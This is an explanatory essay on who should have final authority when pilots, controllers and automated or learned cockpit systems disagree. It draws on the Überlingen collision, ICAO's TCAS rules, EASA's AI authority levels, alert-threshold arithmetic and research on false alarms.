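An acceptance rate alone cannot show whether people respond well. Suppose a share *p* of a machine's challenges are correct, and people comply with a share *c* of the correct ones and a share *w* of the wrong ones. The share of challenges they handle properly is *pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*). Suppose one crew complies with 95 per cent of challenges regardless of merit, while another complies with 80 per cent of correct ones and 20 per cent of wrong ones. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the first crew handles 86 per cent of challenges properly and the second 80 per cent. If it is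 right only half the time, the figures are 50 and 80 per cent.

The sum wrongly treats a missed warning and a needless go-around as equally bad, but it shows why *w* has to be measured. The MUFASA follow-up can't be used to measure it, because every advisory would have worked. In the case of the false engine-fire warning of 1998, the machine was wrong, and the professional pilots followed it.

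## Deciding who has the final say

Aviation law gives the final say on each flight to a person, the pilot in command, who on an airline flight is the captain. ICAO's rules of the air give that pilot final authority over the aircraft. The equivalent US regulation, 14 CFR 91.3, also makes the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft's operation.

Clearances limit that authority. Under 14 CFR 91.123, a US crew may depart from a clearance only if the controller amends it, an emergency exists, or the crew is responding to a TCAS resolution advisory (RA). TCAS is the only machine the rule names. In the climb-clearance case, if a learned assistant warned the crew about the crossing aircraft, they could question or refuse the clearance. But once they had accepted it, the warning alone would not allow them to depart from it unless the danger amounted to an emergency. No general rule obliges a captain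 to act on such an assistant's advice, either.

The exception for RAs is now explicit worldwide, largely because of a collision in which two crews followed different instructions.

### Fifty seconds over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were on crossing tracks at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev carried 69 people, most of them children, and the Boeing carried two pilots. Both aircraft had TCAS. In Zurich, a controller for the Swiss company Skyguide was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual warning of conflicts on his radar display. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger but could not reach him.

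Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last 50 seconds in its 2004 report:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS calls "Traffic, traffic" in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
| 36 | The Tupolev begins to descend. At the same moment its TCAS calls for a climb, and the Boeing's calls for a descent, which the Boeing crew flies |
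| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS is calling for a climb. The pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction and the crew acknowledges it. He then says the other aircraft is to their right, but it is to their left |
| 22 | The Boeing's TCAS calls for a faster descent |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio, but the controller does not register it |
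| 8 | The Tupolev's TCAS calls for a faster climb, and the copilot points this out |
| 0 | The aircraft collide just below 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people |

An instructor in the right-hand seat was in command of the Tupolev, supervising the captain, who was flying. The copilot had no assigned duties on that flight and therefore little standing. While a controller with radar was urging the commander to descend, he heard the machine's contrary instruction twice, once from its synthetic voice and once from the copilot.

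The commander could not have known that the Boeing's TCAS had called for a descent, and the controller did not know about either RA. Only the two TCAS units had information about both RAs, which they had coordinated by data link. The controller's instruction might have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. Both aircraft descended because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

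The immediate causes, according to the BFU, were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev crew kept descending against the RA. The BFU also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. ICAO's guidance left much to the pilot's judgement, and the Tupolev's operations manual treated TCAS as an addition to visual lookout and air traffic control. An incident seventeen months earlier had given warning of the danger. A Japan Airlines crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend, against an RA to climb, and narrowly missed another of the airline's jets in a manoeuvre that injured about 100 people.

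### The rule after the collision

ICAO's procedures, revised in November 2003, require pilots to follow a resolution advisory (RA) at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Even if they don't follow it, they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. After the crew reports an RA, controllers must not try to change the aircraft's flight path. They are also not responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre until the crew has returned to its clearance or accepted a new one.

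IFALPA and IFATCA's joint reminder to members reduces this to a short exchange. A pilot who receives a conflicting instruction replies "Unable, TCAS RA", and a controller who hears of an RA answers "Roger" and issues no further instructions. Engineers also made version 7.1 of TCAS better at detecting when one crew is flying against its RA and at reversing the other crew's RA to match.

The revised rule gives TCAS authority over the controller for a short time and for one purpose. The captain can still refuse a TCAS instruction, but only on narrow grounds. ICAO moved responsibility along with authority, so controllers are not responsible for a manoeuvre they were forbidden to stop.

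Under this rule, a controller can still issue a contrary instruction in good faith for several seconds after an RA, because controllers usually learn of it only when the crew reports it, and the crew's first job is to fly the manoeuvre. The European radar data also show that crews do not reliably follow the rule.

### EASA's levels of authority

ICAO wrote its rule for a single-purpose device. EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024) provides a general scale for learned systems. The paper defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other team member's approval.

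| Level | What the system does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Helps the user choose between options | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides and acts automatically under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts automatically under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, while a user can step in after an alert | Limited |
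| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable |

At Level 2A, the machine helps the user reach the user's own goal, and designers fix in advance which tasks it performs. At Level 2B, the user and the machine share a goal, exchange information about the situation and can redistribute tasks as the flight develops. In EASA's example of a shared descent, the machine manages speed with the throttles and airbrakes while the pilot controls attitude and trim. The pilot is not meant to interfere with the throttles during this time, but must still be able to intervene in anything the machine decides or does, as both 2A and 2B require.

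"Partial" authority at 2B therefore means that the machine can act before the user approves, and the user can cancel the action afterwards. The difference between approving beforehand and cancelling afterwards may be slight in cruise, but it is large close to the ground, because a captain who cancels a go-around the machine has begun cannot recover the seconds and runway already used.

In another EASA example, a machine decides to continue an automatic landing and the pilot goes around instead, which is the more cautious action. In the wet-runway case, the captain would be cancelling a go-around to land, but Level 2 protects both decisions equally.

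A machine that only questions or recommends fits Level 1. A takeover that the pilot can cancel fits Level 2, but a block or takeover that the pilot can't cancel does not. A system's level is the highest it can reach, so an assistant that asks questions for years and flies a go-around once is at least Level 2 the whole time.

A system's level on the scale does not determine whether the system or the human has the final say when they disagree. TCAS is outside the scale because it uses no machine learning. In most aircraft it would otherwise resemble Level 1B, yet procedure requires the pilot to obey it. An airline could also use procedure to make a Level 1 assistant's advice almost binding.

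A separate limit may matter more in the near term. For systems trained on labelled examples, EASA will initially accept learned components only below the two highest levels of development assurance, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It also won't let developers use system architecture to lower the assurance level of those components. A machine that could take control just above a runway would probably require one of those two levels. An assistant that challenges the crew but leaves the flying to them has a more realistic route to approval.

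### The rules that Europe is writing

Issue 02 is guidance for developers and not yet law. EASA published the first proposed rules on 10 November 2025 in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it drafted in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the notice covers Levels 1 and 2, and a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each branch of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the project list the rules on aircrew, controller licensing and air traffic management among those it may affect.

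EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the first notice "classifies AI systems based on their level of authority". It is meant to ensure that operators understand a system's limits and can intervene safely. Systems are not allowed to keep learning in service, so the assistant a crew trained with would not change between approved updates.

EASA had apparently not published the second notice by early September. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, lists the first notice among the agency's recent work but not the second. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect any Level 2 or 3A system to gain approval before 2035.

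EASA has begun to address Level 3. Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper (EASA, 2026), released in June and open for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to operations in which the human is remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the proposal's opening chapters, describes two substitutes for a supervising pilot. Under "remote oversight", a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Under "delegated oversight", an independent technical system imitates human monitoring.

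Delegating oversight to a second machine is hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that natural persons can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. But Article 14 applies to crewed aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which requires EU lawmakers to take such requirements into account when they write aviation rules. This leaves EASA some room to adapt them.

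Compliance with even a clear duty of oversight is difficult to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between simple checklists that may prove ineffective and empirical tests that take far more resources. A checklist could confirm that a cockpit has a disconnect button, but only trials with crews could show whether a pilot would recognise a bad takeover by the AI system and press the button in time. EASA acknowledges in its September paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

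The FAA has no matching scale. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours introducing AI gradually within existing safety processes and warns against describing it in human terms, partly because this can blur who is responsible. EASA plans for human-AI teams, while the FAA prefers to treat AI as equipment. In practice, both approaches still leave the captain in charge for now.

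### Why a person should have the last word

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans "must remain the sole decision-making authority". It warned against rules that could be read as giving AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical work. Boeing's published design philosophy for the 777 begins with the principle that the pilot has final authority over the aeroplane's operation.

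The argument's first premise is that designers cannot foresee every situation a learned system will meet, which few people dispute. According to the blog, EASA accepts in Issue 03 that nobody can check every possible behaviour of such a system.

The next premise is that a person on the scene can recognise when the machine has gone wrong and choose something better. This is often true, but it has to be tested for each kind of decision. The controller in the climb-clearance case may have a plan to turn the crossing aircraft, and a captain may know that a thunderstorm has moved across the go-around path. At Überlingen, however, the people had worse information than the machine and no time to get better information.

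The last premise is that the law holds the captain responsible, and it is unfair to blame a person for an action he could not prevent. Eding Yi, an academic adviser at the University of Hong Kong, similarly writes in the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026) that a person may be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to control the outcome. This could be a reason to give the captain more control, but it could equally be a reason to place responsibility elsewhere, as ICAO did for controllers during an RA. After Überlingen, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees, including managers, none of whom had been handling the two aircraft that night.

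These premises support a human override when the person has time to judge and knows something the machine does not, but not in every case. IFALPA, the pilots' own international association, also makes exceptions. It joined IFATCA in telling crews to "Always follow the RA" from TCAS. It can do so without contradicting itself because TCAS follows published rules and its units coordinate with each other, neither of which is true of a language model advising a single crew.

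### Why a machine should sometimes prevail

Those who would give the machine priority argue first that people have too little time to decide. A crew needs several seconds to notice a warning, understand it and act, and longer to discuss it. The Tupolev crew spent some of the five seconds that ICAO allows for reacting to an RA on a short disagreement about which instruction to follow. But lack of time also prevents people from correcting a machine that is wrong, and several accidents have followed interventions based on faulty sensor data. Time pressure therefore justifies machine priority only if the machine is also more trustworthy than the person who disagrees with it.

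A machine's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often it is right when pilots object. Suppose it intervenes 10,000 times and is right in 9,900 of them. Pilots object to 1 per cent of the correct interventions (99) and 90 per cent of the wrong ones (90). The machine is right in 99 per cent of its interventions but in only 99 of the 189 disputes, or 52 per cent. This figure is lower with better pilots, because more of their objections are to wrong interventions.

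The harm on each side matters too. Let *q* be the share of disputes in which the machine is right, *H* the harm when a human rejects a correct intervention, and *F* the harm when the machine enforces a wrong one. Giving the machine priority causes less expected harm when

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*F*, or equivalently *q* > *F*/(*F* + *H*).

If an overrun is 20 times as harmful as a needless go-around, the threshold is 1/21, so the machine would need to be right in only about one dispute in twenty. If a wrong intervention could cause a crash, *F* is as large as *H*, and the machine must be right in more than half of disputes. The ratio of 20 is invented, and *F* changes from flight to flight, because a go-around with little fuel left is much more serious than one with full reserves.

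Weighing the consequences of a mistake gives more reason to favour the cautious action than to favour the machine. Many airlines already require the pilot flying to go around if either pilot calls for it, because a needless go-around usually does little harm. The rule lets a first officer overrule a captain, and it doesn't depend on first officers having better judgement.

The remaining premise is that two aircraft can avoid each other only if their manoeuvres are coordinated, so even an excellent pilot acting alone can make matters worse. This is a strong reason to follow TCAS, which coordinates the manoeuvres, but a weak reason to follow a learned assistant unless it has also coordinated with the other people and machines involved.

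### Writing an authority table

The two arguments conflict less when applied to specific situations. Yi suggests separating decisions that machines may make alone, decisions that need human confirmation, and emergency decisions that people review afterwards. An authority table assigns each foreseeable disagreement to one of these categories. An airline or control centre would write it before the system enters service, with the pilots or controllers who will use it.

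Each row should cover one decision at one stage, because the answer can change as time runs out. Whoever fills in the row estimates how much time remains and subtracts the time needed to carry out the action, which leaves the time for discussion. They then list what each party knows that the other does not, and how hard it would be to undo a mistake. In the last entry, they state who may override whom and what event ends that right. The TCAS entry below is the existing rule, and the entries for the two invented cases are proposals.

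| Decision | Time to discuss | Who has the better information | Can the action be undone? | Who may override whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet runway, just over a minute from touchdown | Less than a minute | The machine has the latest wind and landing distance. The crew knows the fuel, the weather ahead and the look of the runway | The crew can land later after a needless go-around. Nobody can undo an overrun | The machine may call for a go-around. The captain must fly it unless he states a safety reason, and the machine may not take control |
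| Wet runway, after the crew selects reverse thrust | None | The crew can feel the braking, and the machine can measure it | No, because going around is now more dangerous than stopping | The captain decides. The machine may call for more braking but not for a go-around |
| Climb clearance, before the controller issues it | A minute or more | The machine has the predicted paths. The controller has a plan for both aircraft | Yes, at almost no cost | The controller may override the machine. It may hold a typed clearance only until he confirms it |
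| Climb clearance, after the aircraft starts to climb | Shrinking from minutes to seconds | Usually the controller, who can speak to both crews | Yes, by a new clearance, until the aircraft are too close | The controller may override the machine, which may not instruct a crew |
| TCAS RA | None | TCAS, which has coordinated with the other aircraft if that also carries it | The crew can return to its clearance afterwards. Nobody can undo a collision | The RA overrides the controller. The captain may refuse it only if following it would endanger the aircraft |

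The first row gives the assistant the same standing as a first officer who calls for a go-around. Its advice becomes nearly binding, but it never takes control of the aircraft, so the system could stay at Level 1. A captain who states a reason also leaves a record that the airline can review. But if the assistant raised many false alarms, crews would soon learn to have a reason ready, and the airline would have to withdraw the assistant's right to make the call.

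Anyone who writes a table should check it against the procedures of everyone else who may be involved. At Überlingen, the Boeing crew followed TCAS, while the Tupolev crew put the controller's instructions above it. Press accounts conflict over who accepts SMART's recommendations, which suggests that procedures can also be inconsistent within a single organisation.

A party's right to the final say should end with an event that people can see or hear, such as a pilot selecting reverse thrust or the words "Clear of conflict". Otherwise, two parties may both think they are in charge, or each may think the other is.

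### When the machine replaces the second pilot

Every arrangement so far assumes two pilots. Manufacturers and airlines have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies during the cruise while the other rests, and eventually single-pilot operations. The rules do not yet allow either for large airliners. US regulations, for instance, require at least two pilots on every airline flight.

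EASA commissioned a study of both ideas from a group led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which completed it in 2025. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. They were concerned, among other things, that a lone pilot could fall ill or asleep, that a colleague woken in an emergency would be groggy, and that the pilots could not cross-check each other while one was resting. EASA then began studying whether "smart cockpits" could first make two-pilot flights safer.

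Losing the second pilot's cross-check changes how a disagreement with a machine unfolds. A first officer can support the machine's objection or notice that it makes no sense, but a pilot flying alone can get a third opinion only from the ground. Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues argue in *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era* (2026) that pilots also correct small drifts in each other's performance and steady each other under stress, which software does not do by itself. They want the remaining pilot to keep final authority and propose starting single-pilot flights with cargo or simple routes. Their case rests largely on human-factors theory and their own earlier work, but it fits the concerns in EASA's study.

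A lone pilot with final authority may become unfit to use it. EASA gives a virtual co-pilot in a reduced-crew aircraft as an example of Level 2B, where the human can intervene in everything the machine does. But a pilot who has fainted cannot intervene, and a confused pilot may intervene wrongly. In a two-pilot crew, the other pilot would notice and take control. A machine could do the same only if it had a rule for determining when the pilot's authority had lapsed.

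Unresponsiveness is the easiest test for when a machine should take control. Garmin's Autoland, a rule-based emergency system for light aircraft, can take over when a pilot stops responding, and a pilot who recovers can switch it off. An authority table could include that arrangement as one row, but the row would not cover a pilot who is awake and dangerous. In March 2015 the first officer of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. To stop him, a machine would have had to refuse a responsive pilot's commands, which EASA's Level 2 does not allow.

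## Deciding when the machine should object

An authority table specifies who prevails in a disagreement, but the designers must also decide when the machine should start one. A machine that objects whenever it detects a slight chance of error will keep interrupting people over sound decisions, while one that waits until an error is nearly certain will fail to flag many real errors. The right threshold between these extremes depends on how likely the human is to be wrong and how much harm a needless objection or a missed error would do.

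### The threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the human's decision is wrong, given all the data the machine has. A needless objection has a cost, C_false, which covers the distraction, the time spent checking and sometimes an unnecessary go-around. Silence about a real error costs C_miss. If the machine objects, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false, and if it stays silent, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Objecting is therefore the cheaper choice when

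*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a needless objection, the machine should object whenever the probability that the human is wrong exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. It should therefore object even when there is a 95 per cent chance that the human is right.

This condition has the same form as the earlier one for giving a machine priority in a dispute, but a needless objection usually wastes only a few seconds because the human can reject it. Letting a machine object is therefore much easier to justify than letting it overrule the human.

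The formula assumes that people act on every justified objection. If they act on only half of them, an objection prevents 10 units of harm on average instead of 20, and the threshold rises to 1/11, or 9.1 per cent. Stronger interventions also need higher thresholds. If wrongly holding back a typed clearance does 5 units of harm, the machine should hold one back only when *p* exceeds 5/25, or 20 per cent. An assistant could therefore ask a question when *p* is 6 per cent but block nothing until *p* exceeds 20 per cent.

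### Why most objections will be needless

Trained pilots and controllers rarely make serious errors, so most objections from even a good machine will be false. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is wrong, and the machine catches 95 per cent of the errors and objects to 1 per cent of the sound decisions. In 100,000 decisions there are 100 errors, of which it catches 95. It also objects to 999 of the 99,900 sound decisions. Only 95 of its 1,094 objections, or 8.7 per cent, are justified.

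Changing one input at a time shows which improvement helps most:

| Change | Share of objections that are justified |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7% |
| The machine catches every error | 9.1% |
| It objects to 0.1% of sound decisions instead of 1% | 48.7% |
| One decision in 100 is wrong instead of one in 1,000 | 49.0% |

Catching the last few errors barely changes the share of objections that are correct, although it may still save lives. Reducing false objections raises that share far more. Designers can also raise it by limiting the machine to situations where errors are more common. For example, an assistant that checks only landings on wet runways with a tailwind will be right more often when it objects than one that checks every landing.

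A share of 8.7 per cent is low but above the threshold of 4.8 per cent, so these objections are still worth raising. But the margin is narrow. If the machine objected to 2 per cent of sound decisions, the share would fall to 4.5 per cent, and with these costs staying silent would be better.

The machine is much more reliable when it stays silent than when it objects. Of the 98,906 decisions it lets pass without objecting, five are errors, or about one in 20,000. People who work with it would have good reason to doubt each objection, but so little reason to doubt its silence that they might stop checking for themselves.

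### What false alarms and misses do to people

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler separate two responses to an alerting system. Compliance is the tendency to act when the system gives an alert, and reliance is the tendency not to act when it gives none. In principle the two are independent. False alarms give people a reason to comply less, and misses give them a reason to rely less.

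Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. In half of the 80 trials the gauge went outside its safe range, and the student had to press a key. One group had no help, and another had a voice alert that was always right. The third group's alert gave 32 false alarms but missed no failures, and the fourth group's missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms.

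Students with the perfect alert responded to a true alarm in 0.41 seconds, and those whose system missed failures were just as fast, at 0.37. Those who had experienced false alarms took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students with no alert took to notice a failure. As expected, students with the miss-prone system relied on it less. They watched the gauge themselves and overlooked only 5 per cent of the failures the system missed, but they did worse at the joystick task.

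False alarms also damaged reliance. Students in that group tracked the target worse even while the alert was silent, which suggests they were checking the gauge unnecessarily. Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations, including that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and so may lower trust in the whole system. They conclude that false alarms do more harm overall than misses.

Experiments with cockpit traffic displays are less consistent about how false alerts affect other work. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less as false alerts increased, but performed better on a task that stood in for flying the aircraft. In a dissertation on similar alerts, Colcombe found that more false alerts worsened performance on the other task.

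Outside the laboratory, false alarms may do less damage. Controllers' radar displays carry a conflict alert, a rule-based warning that two aircraft may come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 of these alerts from US en route centres and judged 45 per cent to be false, with a range from 28 to 58 per cent. If false alarms made controllers ignore real ones, the "cry wolf" effect, centres with more false alerts should have had more missed or late responses to true ones. Controllers at these centres did fail to respond more often, but the researchers found no evidence that the alerts they missed were true, or that they responded more slowly. The team's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, adds that losses of separation were no more common at these centres.

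The share of false alerts doesn't explain the difference, because it was almost the same in both studies. In the students' false-alarm group, 32 of 72 alerts (44 per cent) were false. But the students had no other quick way to detect a failure, and all their false alarms came within 40 minutes. Controllers were already following the aircraft and often changed a flight path before the alert appeared. In *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) found the same pattern at US facilities, where most alerts drew no response and controllers who did act had usually done so before the alert.

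False objections therefore probably do the most damage when people cannot easily check them. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers complied less, and relied more on the system, when a conflict was hard to visualise. In the climb-clearance case, a controller can dismiss a false objection within seconds by looking at the crossing aircraft. In the wet-runway case, the captain has no quick way to check an estimate of tyre grip, so a few false alarms could make pilots stop trusting the assistant. However, the field study compared only a few centres, and controllers may have become used to their alerts over many years.

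Even experienced users will tolerate only so many false alarms. Specialists who reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an upper-airspace control system in West Africa judged 313 of them false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). By the threshold formula, alerts with that record are worth raising only if a miss does more than about 157 times as much harm as a false alarm. A collision easily meets that condition, but the alerts can help prevent one only if controllers still look at them after hundreds of false ones.

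### Correct alerts that nobody needs

Engineers use the term "nuisance alert" for an alert that follows its rule correctly but is still useless, as distinct from one caused by bad data or a faulty calculation. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings in US en route centres were nuisances.

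TCAS has the same problem. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, analysed 36,689 RAs recorded around five large US metropolitan areas in 2008 and 2009. In 66 per cent of them, the aircraft passed about 500 feet apart vertically, which is the normal gap between an airliner under air traffic control and a light aircraft flown by sight. TCAS responds to any predicted gap under about 600 feet. Another 7 per cent involved aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart, as their clearances required. About three-quarters of the RAs may therefore have come from procedures working as intended.

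Most of these RAs required little of the crew. Some only required pilots to keep their present vertical speed within limits, and others to reduce a climb or descent that they were about to end anyway. About 15 per cent called for a climb or a descent. Olszta and Olson defend even the mildest advisories, because two aircraft 500 feet apart have very little time if one of them suddenly climbs or descends. On this view, the 600-foot limit is deliberately set to trigger RAs readily, because a missed conflict could kill hundreds of people. But with each mild advisory, pilots also learn that an RA usually turns out to be nothing. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, caution that a crew's failure to follow an RA does not by itself show that safety suffered.

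In Europe, the level-off is the bigger problem. TCAS projects each aircraft's present climb or descent forward and has no information that the crew intends to level off. *The Airbus TCAS Alert Prevention (TCAP)* (Botargues, 2012) gives the example of an A320 climbing towards 13,000 feet at 2,800 feet per minute while an A340 descends towards 14,000 feet at 2,200 feet per minute. Both crews are flying exactly as cleared, but they get an RA when the aircraft are at 12,300 and 14,700 feet, because the aircraft would reach the same height in 29 seconds if neither levelled off.

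Pilots can prevent such RAs by slowing their climb or descent near the cleared altitude, and several authorities recommend it. Botargues reports that they rarely do. Airbus therefore changed the autopilot rather than the TCAS thresholds. With TCAS Alert Prevention, the autopilot responds to a traffic advisory by starting to level off early, typically flying the last 2,000 feet at no more than 1,500 feet per minute. If the A320 in the example slowed to that rate and the other aircraft did not slow, the time to close the 2,400 feet of height between them would rise to 39 seconds, which is longer than any RA threshold. One equipped aircraft can therefore prevent an RA for both crews. It takes about 40 seconds longer to reach the cleared altitude, but only when there is traffic nearby.

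The evidence for the system comes from simulation. SESAR's *VR-TCAP Validation report for new possible altitude capture laws*, from the European air traffic research programme, estimated that the system would cut the chance of an RA during a 1,000-foot level-off by a factor of 30, from one unwanted RA per 1,600 flight hours to one per 50,000. The factor of 30 is more useful than these absolute rates, because the report assumed that RAs of all kinds were about eight times as common as EUROCONTROL's radar study later found. The system also added some RAs when one aircraft climbed or descended past another's level, mostly where separation was already inadequate. A later summary, SESAR's *Altitude capture laws improving compatibility with ACAS*, found no reduction in the protection TCAS provides.

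Airbus has since made Alert Prevention standard on every A350 and on all A320-family aircraft built since early 2021, according to its *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*. Alert Prevention would help much less around the US cities that Olszta and Olson studied, where only 7 per cent of RAs came from 1,000-foot level-offs. Designers need to learn which routine situation causes their machine's nuisance alerts before choosing a remedy. If they can change that situation, they may not have to make the machine less sensitive.

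### Judging an action without knowing its purpose

The level-off is a simple example of a general problem, which is that a machine can measure what people are doing but often has no data on why. A crew that turns off its route may have made a mistake or be avoiding a storm. An assistant that treats every departure from the plan as an error will object most often to people who are adapting sensibly.

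More data on crews' intentions would help, but it isn't enough on its own to justify a system staying silent. TCAS could in principle use the altitude that the crew has selected on the autopilot. But crews sometimes select the wrong altitude or fly through the right one, and a system that stayed silent because of the selected altitude would miss those errors. SESAR notes that if an aircraft climbing or descending fast failed to level off, only a few seconds would remain before a possible collision.

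*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) proposes Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA), which replaces the human's action with one from a learned "copilot" only if the copilot's action is better for every goal the human might have. The machine therefore doesn't need to work out the human's actual goal. IDA uses this test to decide when to take over, but the same test could decide when to object.

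The researchers first train an expert program, by trial and error in a simulator, to estimate the total future score *Q* that follows from an action *a* in situation *s* when the goal is *g*. They then train the copilot on the expert's behaviour with all information about goals removed. At each moment IDA calculates

*A* = average over all goals of sign[*Q*(*s*, copilot's action | *g*) − *Q*(*s*, human's action | *g*)].

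The sign is +1 where the copilot's action is better and −1 where it is worse. IDA intervenes only when *A* = 1. With nine possible goals, an action that is better for eight and worse for one gives *A* = 7/9, so the human keeps control.

McMahan and colleagues prove that IDA performs at least as well as a near-perfect pilot acting alone, and at least as well as the copilot when the pilot is very bad. They tested IDA on eight people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a rocket to one of nine landing sites. Players alone landed at the right site in 14 per cent of attempts. A copilot that adjusted every input raised this to 68 per cent, and IDA raised it to 92 per cent. Players crashed more often with IDA (8 per cent) than with the constant copilot (4 per cent), but the constant copilot often prevented them from landing at all. Players also felt more in control with IDA.

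Few of the players could manage the game unaided, so it is weak evidence of how an airline captain would fare. The method also needs accurate values of *Q*. The researchers found that an expert program trained from too narrow a set of starting positions judged unfamiliar situations badly, which made IDA less effective. The same problem could arise in real emergencies, which are often unfamiliar.

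The rule suits actions that are bad whatever the goal, such as letting the rocket flip over. In aviation, it would justify objecting to a descent into terrain, but it could permit too much elsewhere, because the machine stays silent if even one far-fetched goal makes sense of an action. It also ignores how much better one action is than the other. McMahan and colleagues suggest that later versions could weight each goal by its likelihood and drop the unlikely ones.

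Weighting the goals by probability would connect IDA to the threshold formula, because the probability that the human is wrong would then be the total probability of the goals for which the action is a mistake. IDA currently intervenes only when that total is 100 per cent, while the cost ratio of 1 to 20 sets the threshold for objecting at 4.8 per cent. The strict rule makes sense for taking control from someone, and the looser one for asking a question.

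### Choosing the moment

The harm an objection could do changes from minute to minute, so the threshold for objecting should change too. Aircraft already do this crudely by suppressing alerts in some phases of flight. On the Airbus A320, most lesser warnings stay silent from 80 knots on the take-off roll until about 1,500 feet, because a startled crew might abandon a take-off that would be safer to continue. An engine fire warning still sounds. TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground, where a manoeuvre could be more dangerous than the traffic.

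A machine-learning assistant would need similar limits on when it can raise each type of objection. During the take-off roll, it might delay questioning a fuel calculation until the climb has begun, but immediately report that the runway is too short, while the crew can still stop.

Controllers have no equivalent of the take-off roll, and their workload can rise without warning. A controller who is giving one crew an instruction and listening for the readback may lose track of both if a voice interrupts. Colcombe found that sound alerts tended to pull attention quickly to the new problem and away from the task in progress. The machine could wait for the controller to release the microphone key, which might take only a few seconds.

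Waiting can also help, because new data may confirm the error or show that there is none. But the machine must object early enough for the controller to understand the message and issue an instruction, and for the aircraft to respond, before the predicted conflict. A machine that always waits for certainty will often object too late.

Other alerts may arrive at the same time. According to FlightGlobal, the controller's conflict alert normally comes well before the pilots' resolution advisory (RA), but in some kinds of conflict the two can appear almost together. Once a crew reports an RA, an AI assistant should withdraw any proposal to change that aircraft's path.

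### Working through the climb clearance

In the climb-clearance case, suppose the crossing aircraft at 35,000 feet will come within five nautical miles of the airliner in four minutes. The airliner must climb from 33,000 feet to above 36,000 feet by then, which requires an average of at least 750 feet per minute. The assistant estimates a 30 per cent chance that it will climb more slowly than that and, from past traffic, an 80 per cent chance that the controller already plans to turn the crossing aircraft. All these figures are invented.

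The clearance is a mistake only if the climb is too slow and the controller has no such plan. If the two are independent, the probability of a mistake is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 per cent. That exceeds the 4.8 per cent threshold for a question, so the assistant should highlight the crossing aircraft before the controller sends the clearance. The probability is well below the 20 per cent needed to hold the clearance back.

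Now suppose the controller is helping another crew with an emergency, and an interruption would do three times as much harm. The threshold for a question becomes 3/23, or 13 per cent, and the assistant should wait. If the controller and the aircraft together need 90 seconds to respond, the assistant can wait at most two and a half minutes.

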